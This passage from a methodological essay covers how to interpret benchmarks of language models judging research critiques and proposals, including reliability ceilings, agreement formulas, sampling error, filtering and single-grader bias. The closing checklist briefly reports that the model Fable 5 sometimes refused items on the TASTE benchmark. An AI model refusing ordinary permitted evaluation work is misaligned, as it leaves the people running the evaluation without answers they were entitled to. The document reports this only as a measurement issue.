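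Dividing a score by the ceiling gives a rough estimate of the true correlation. A model with an LMCA score of 68 would have a true correlation of about 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80. This works only if the model's errors are unrelated to the graders' errors. If a model and the graders both overrate long critiques, for example, their shared mistake raises the score, and the model could exceed the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on how carefully people made the labels. For the early version of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues treated the average of everyone's final ratings on 52 critiques as the truth and measured how far the main grader's ratings were from it. A perfect model would have an average error of 0.126 against her first ratings and 0.079 against the ratings she had double-checked. GPT-5's error against her first ratings was 0.206. A model that reduced this to 0.126 would have reached the ceiling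 on the first ratings, but the checked ratings could still be used to tell which of two such models was better. The estimates of 0.126 and 0.079 are probably a little low because the average includes her own ratings.

A correlation also doesn't show whether a model's scores are too high or too low overall. A model that gave every critique half the experts' score would correlate perfectly with them. Mean squared error does penalise this, but it also rewards hedging. A model that is right 80% of the time about whether a critique deserves 0 or 1 can reduce its error from 0.20 to 0.16 by answering 0.17 and 0.83 instead. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few leading models did better on this measure than giving every critique the dataset's average score. A builder who reported only mean squared error could easily conclude that most models can't judge arguments at all, when many of them ranked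 the critiques fairly well.

### Why human agreement isn't the ceiling

A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other, although reports often chart human agreement as an upper limit. When two people disagree, the error may come from either of them. A perfect system makes no errors of its own, so it should agree with each person more often than they agree with each other. With a label reliability of 0.72, two people's scores correlate at 0.72, while a perfect system's scores correlate with either person's at 0.85.

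For yes-or-no questions, suppose two graders are each right with probability $a$ and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $p = a^2 + (1-a)^2$. Solving for $a$ gives

$$a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2p - 1}}{2}$$

In TASTE, other researchers agreed with the gold labels about 77% of the time. By the formula, this implies that the labels are about 87% accurate, so a perfect model would score about 87% rather than 77%. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of preferences, which implies an accuracy of about 62%, so a model scoring 60% on those labels would be almost perfect.

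The formula makes strong assumptions:

- every question has a right answer;
- both graders are equally accurate, and right more often than wrong;
- the questions are equally hard;
- one grader's mistakes don't make the other's more likely.

TASTE breaks several of these. The gold labels come from researchers who were strongly confident and saw a large difference between the proposals, while the researchers checking them could have any level of confidence, so the gold labels are probably more accurate than the checks. If the two accuracies are $a$ and $b$ and the errors are independent, agreement is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Agreement of 77% fits gold labels that are 95% accurate and checks that are 80% accurate, but it also fits gold labels at 84% and checks at 90%. Under the same assumption, the accuracy of the gold labels could be anything from 77% to 100%.

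The checks are also noisier than one person's preference would be, because in 74 of the 92 pairs the two outside scores could come from different people, and one might be stricter than the other. Baig and colleagues think this makes their estimate of human agreement slightly too low.

Other departures from the assumptions make the formula overstate accuracy. In the earlier example with 60 easy items and 40 that people could only guess at, two people agreed on 80% of the items and each was right on 80%, but the formula gives an accuracy of 89%. Shared mistakes have a similar effect. All ten TASTE researchers came from two organisations in the same field, so they may well have been wrong about some of the same proposals.

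The first assumption is the hardest to defend, since many of the researchers' disagreements came from how they weighted importance, tractability and novelty. The arithmetic can still be useful without a right answer. Suppose 87% of researchers prefer one proposal in every pair and 13% sincerely prefer the other. Two random researchers will then agree 77% of the time, and a model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a random researcher 87% of the time. The ceiling is still 87%, but a model that reached it would be good at predicting the majority's taste, which may not be good.

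### How much of a score could be luck

If a model gets 60% on 92 pairs, the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{92}} \approx 0.10$$

or about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5's 60% on TASTE is thus compatible with a true rate anywhere from 50% to 70%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 370 pairs, and reducing it to three would take more than 1,000.

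The true margins are wider because TASTE's pairs reuse proposals. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get several pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs that include none of those four, human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 gets 62%, which shrinks the gap between researchers and the model from 17 points to 8. With only 52 pairs, a gap that size could easily be chance.

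The human figure is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, so they had to choose which pairs to drop. When they made that choice at random many times, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. By the formula above, that variation alone would put the ceiling anywhere from 82% to 90%.

Testing many models creates a further problem, because the best score is partly due to luck. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, there would be a roughly 40–50% chance that at least one scored about 60%. Fable 5's 60% would therefore be weak evidence of any ability on its own. But its score also rose with more reasoning in two different formats, so it probably wasn't just the luckiest guesser.

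Changing the prompt can affect a score as much as chance does. In the main TASTE results, the model predicts which proposal a particular researcher scored higher, with the researcher identified only by a code. Baig and colleagues also asked models to choose the better proposal by their own judgement.

| | Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the researcher, 92 pairs | 60% | 51% | 56% |
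| Own judgement, 92 pairs | 60% | 62% | 62% |
| Predict the researcher, 52 pairs | 62% | 56% | 40% |
| Own judgement, 52 pairs | 57% | 62% | 53% |

Opus 5 is 9 points behind Fable 5 in the first row and 2 points ahead in the second. Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, ties for first in the second row but drops to 53% without the repeated proposals. The benchmark gives some support to the claim that these models predict researchers' confident preferences worse than other researchers do, but it doesn't support any ranking of the models.

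Even a benchmark large enough to measure a difference precisely can be misread if the report gives only one number. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could judge if 1,099 machine-learning research proposals were methodologically sound, meaning that the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis. On average, the models approved 74.0% of the proposals labelled unsound. When the prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, they approved 19.9% of them.

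The stricter prompt made the models reject more proposals of both kinds without making them any better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. The share of sound proposals they recognised fell from 91.8% to 36.2%. The average of their accuracy on sound proposals and their accuracy on unsound ones was 59% with the first prompt and 58% with the stricter one. GPT-5.4 went from rejecting 65% of the unsound proposals to rejecting every proposal, including the sound ones.

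### More graders or more items

Adding graders makes each label more reliable, while adding items makes the score less dependent on luck. Turned round, the Spearman–Brown formula converts one grader's reliability, $r_1$, into that of a panel of $k$ graders:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

If one grader has a reliability of 0.40, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67, and the average of five has 2.0 / 2.6 = 0.77. The gains shrink quickly, and ten graders reach only 0.87.

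Suppose a builder can afford 600 gradings and wants to test a model whose true correlation with the construct is 0.80.

| Design | Reliability of labels | Ceiling | Model's expected score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 items, one grader each | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.51 | ±0.06 |
| 200 items, three graders each | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.65 | ±0.08 |
| 120 items, five graders each | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.70 | ±0.09 |

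The model is the same in every row, but it looks best in the last. Dividing each score by its ceiling makes the scores comparable and gives 0.80 every time. The margins of error are then 0.09, 0.10 and 0.10, so the three designs measure the model almost equally well. A difference between raw scores on two benchmarks may therefore reflect only how many graders each builder hired.

The choice therefore depends mostly on what else the builder needs. If good items are hard to write, it makes sense to add graders to get more from each one. If items are easy to write, one grader is reasonable for most of them, but the builder needs a random sample with several graders, because otherwise nobody can estimate the reliability or the ceiling. The builder also needs more graders per item to find out which items people disagree on.

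The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that each item's graders are a random draw from the same group and that their errors are independent. Three colleagues who trained together will share some errors, and averaging their scores won't remove those errors. The formula also treats sincere differences in values as noise. With enough graders, the average score for a value-laden item can be very reliable even if half the graders strongly disagree with the other half.

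Cooper and colleagues point out that adding obviously weak critiques to LMCA can make some measures less informative. If experts give 20 bad critiques scores between 0.01 and 0.08, the exact numbers are mostly noise, but a measure that averages errors over all critiques still counts every one of them. The one good critique in the set, which a model most needs to recognise, then has little effect on the result. To reduce this problem, LMCA's ranking measure weights each mistake in ranking a pair of critiques by the difference between their expert scores.

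### What filtering leaves out

Many builders get cleaner labels by keeping only items on which graders are confident or agree. The filters in TASTE raised agreement with outside researchers but removed most of the data. Of the 285 preferences recorded after discussion between proposals for the same prompt, only 18 had both strong confidence and a gap of at least two points. Adding pairs from different prompts brought the total to 166, and the limit on repeated proposals reduced it to 92.

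The remaining comparisons test large differences. Scores of 2 or 3 made up 72% of the researchers' ratings, so most possible comparisons were too close for the benchmark to include. A research manager choosing from a shortlist often has to make such close comparisons. If a future model scored 85% on TASTE, it could probably tell a weak proposal from a strong one, but we still wouldn't know whether it could help with the shortlist.

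TASTE keeps some contested pairs because it selects pairs by one researcher's confidence rather than by agreement among researchers. The outside researchers had a majority preference on 79 pairs, and on 16 of these the majority disagreed with the gold label. Fable 5 matched the gold label on 64% of the pairs where the majority agreed with it and on 56% of the pairs where the majority didn't, so it would also score about 60% if the outside majority supplied the labels. Its modest score is therefore not just a result of using one confident person's preference as the standard.

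SoundnessBench filters much more heavily and selects directly for agreement. Ho and colleagues started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept only those whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores. They labeled papers with an average score of 3 or more sound and those with an average of 2 or less unsound, and dropped the rest. They then used a language model to extract the research plan from each paper without its results, and discarded extractions that the paper didn't support well enough. The final 1,099 proposals come from about 3% of the original papers.

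Even these labels are less reliable than the reviewers' agreement suggests. The reviewers had read complete papers, so a disappointing result could have lowered their opinion of a good plan. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The published results imply that the new judgements matched the old labels on about 260 proposals (80%), with a kappa of about 0.53. The researchers rejected about 50 of the 119 plans labelled sound, but approved only 17 of the 208 labelled unsound.

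Some of that disagreement comes from the missing results and some from the judgement of a single researcher. Part of it might also be a side effect of the filter, because a small panel can agree by chance. Suppose three graders assess 1,000 items, of which 600 are clear and 400 are so contested that each grader's answer is a coin toss. If the builder keeps only unanimous items, all 600 clear ones remain, along with about 100 contested ones. The original graders agree on every remaining item, but a new grader would agree with the labels on only 93%. A builder should therefore never report agreement among the grades used to select the items.

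Filtering a test down to the clearest cases makes a bad result more convincing, because a model that does badly on those will probably do no better on the rest. A good result is weaker evidence, since the model may still fail on ordinary cases. The main finding of SoundnessBench is a failure, so the filtering strengthens it. The finding also doesn't depend on the reviewers having seen the results. On the 327 proposals, models approved 65.3% of the plans that the reviewers' scores marked as unsound and 64.8% of those that the researchers rejected. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how well people would do on the same test, because one judgement per proposal isn't enough to establish a human ceiling.

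They also created items with a known answer by inserting severe flaws into 100 proposals labelled sound, so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the damaged versions. This method gives very clean labels without removing contested items, but it tests only the kinds of flaw someone thought to insert. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to subtler flaws.

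A builder who filters out items can keep them as a second test set, for instance to check whether a model can predict how people divide on them. The share of items excluded also shows how much of the original question the main score covers. If a model was right on 80% of the clear cases, and those were only 10% of all cases, the result doesn't show that the model was right 80% of the time overall.

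### Relying on one grader

More than half of LMCA's critiques have only one rater. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and the dataset has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques can have both her rating and someone else's.

Using one main grader has advantages. Cooper knows the codebook better than anyone else could after a day of training, and no critique gets a low score just because a stricter person graded it. Her own strictness doesn't affect a correlation if she applies it equally to every critique. Preferences that apply only to some critiques are a problem, however. If she gives less credit than most experts to objections based on intuition, for example, a model whose ratings reflect the same preference will score higher than an equally good model whose ratings don't. Having her rate another thousand critiques would make the scores more precise but wouldn't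 reduce that advantage. Asking her to regrade old critiques wouldn't reveal it, because she would presumably give similar scores.

A model can learn Cooper's lasting preferences if it sees enough of her ratings, as the model in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* did. But a ceiling estimated from agreement between experts treats those preferences as noise that no system could predict. If a model trained on her ratings scored above 85, it might have learned to imitate her unusually well.

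Some evidence suggests that the early results didn't depend much on matching Cooper's ratings. On the 52 critiques that several people rated, GPT-5's error was 0.206 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.169 against the average of everyone's final ratings, as we would expect if part of its apparent error came from noise in a single person's first attempt. Other experts' ratings were also closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were in each of three comparisons, which covered between 103 and 209 critiques each.

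TASTE had ten researchers, but a few of them supplied most of its gold labels. Only researchers who were strongly confident could supply one. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92, another supplied 27, and four supplied none. A model that learned the first researcher's habits well enough to predict 80% of those 38 preferences, and guessed on the other 54, would score about 62%. It would slightly beat the best model in the main results without having learned anything about what researchers in general prefer. In Baig and colleagues' tests with examples of past preferences, one model did look for such habits, noting that a researcher tended to mark down proposals that relied heavily on synthetic data.

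A builder can test for this by scoring each model separately against each grader who supplied enough labels. If the same model comes first every time, the choice of main grader probably doesn't matter much for that comparison. If the order changes, the builder should have other people grade a random sample of the main grader's items from every topic. The sample shouldn't be limited to items that look difficult, because a grader's lasting preference can affect easy-looking items too.

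### What an evaluation report should state

- **The question.** The exact instructions to graders and models, and whether a model had to give its own judgement or predict someone else's.
- **The graders.** Who they were, how many graded each item, and what share of the final labels came from the busiest one.
- **Agreement.** How often graders agreed before any discussion, on a random sample of unfiltered items, with the table of answers as well as a coefficient.
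- **The filters.** How many items each step removed, and how graders and models did on the removed items.
- **The ceiling.** What a perfect system could expect to score, how the builder estimated this, and how far the estimate could be off.
- **The margin of error.** A figure that allows for repeated items and graders, along with the number of models and prompts the builder tried.
- **Simple baselines.** The scores for guessing, for always giving the most common answer, and for a crude rule such as preferring the longer text.
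- **Missing answers.** How often each model refused and what the builder did about it. On TASTE, for example, another model's answer sometimes stood in when Fable 5 refused.
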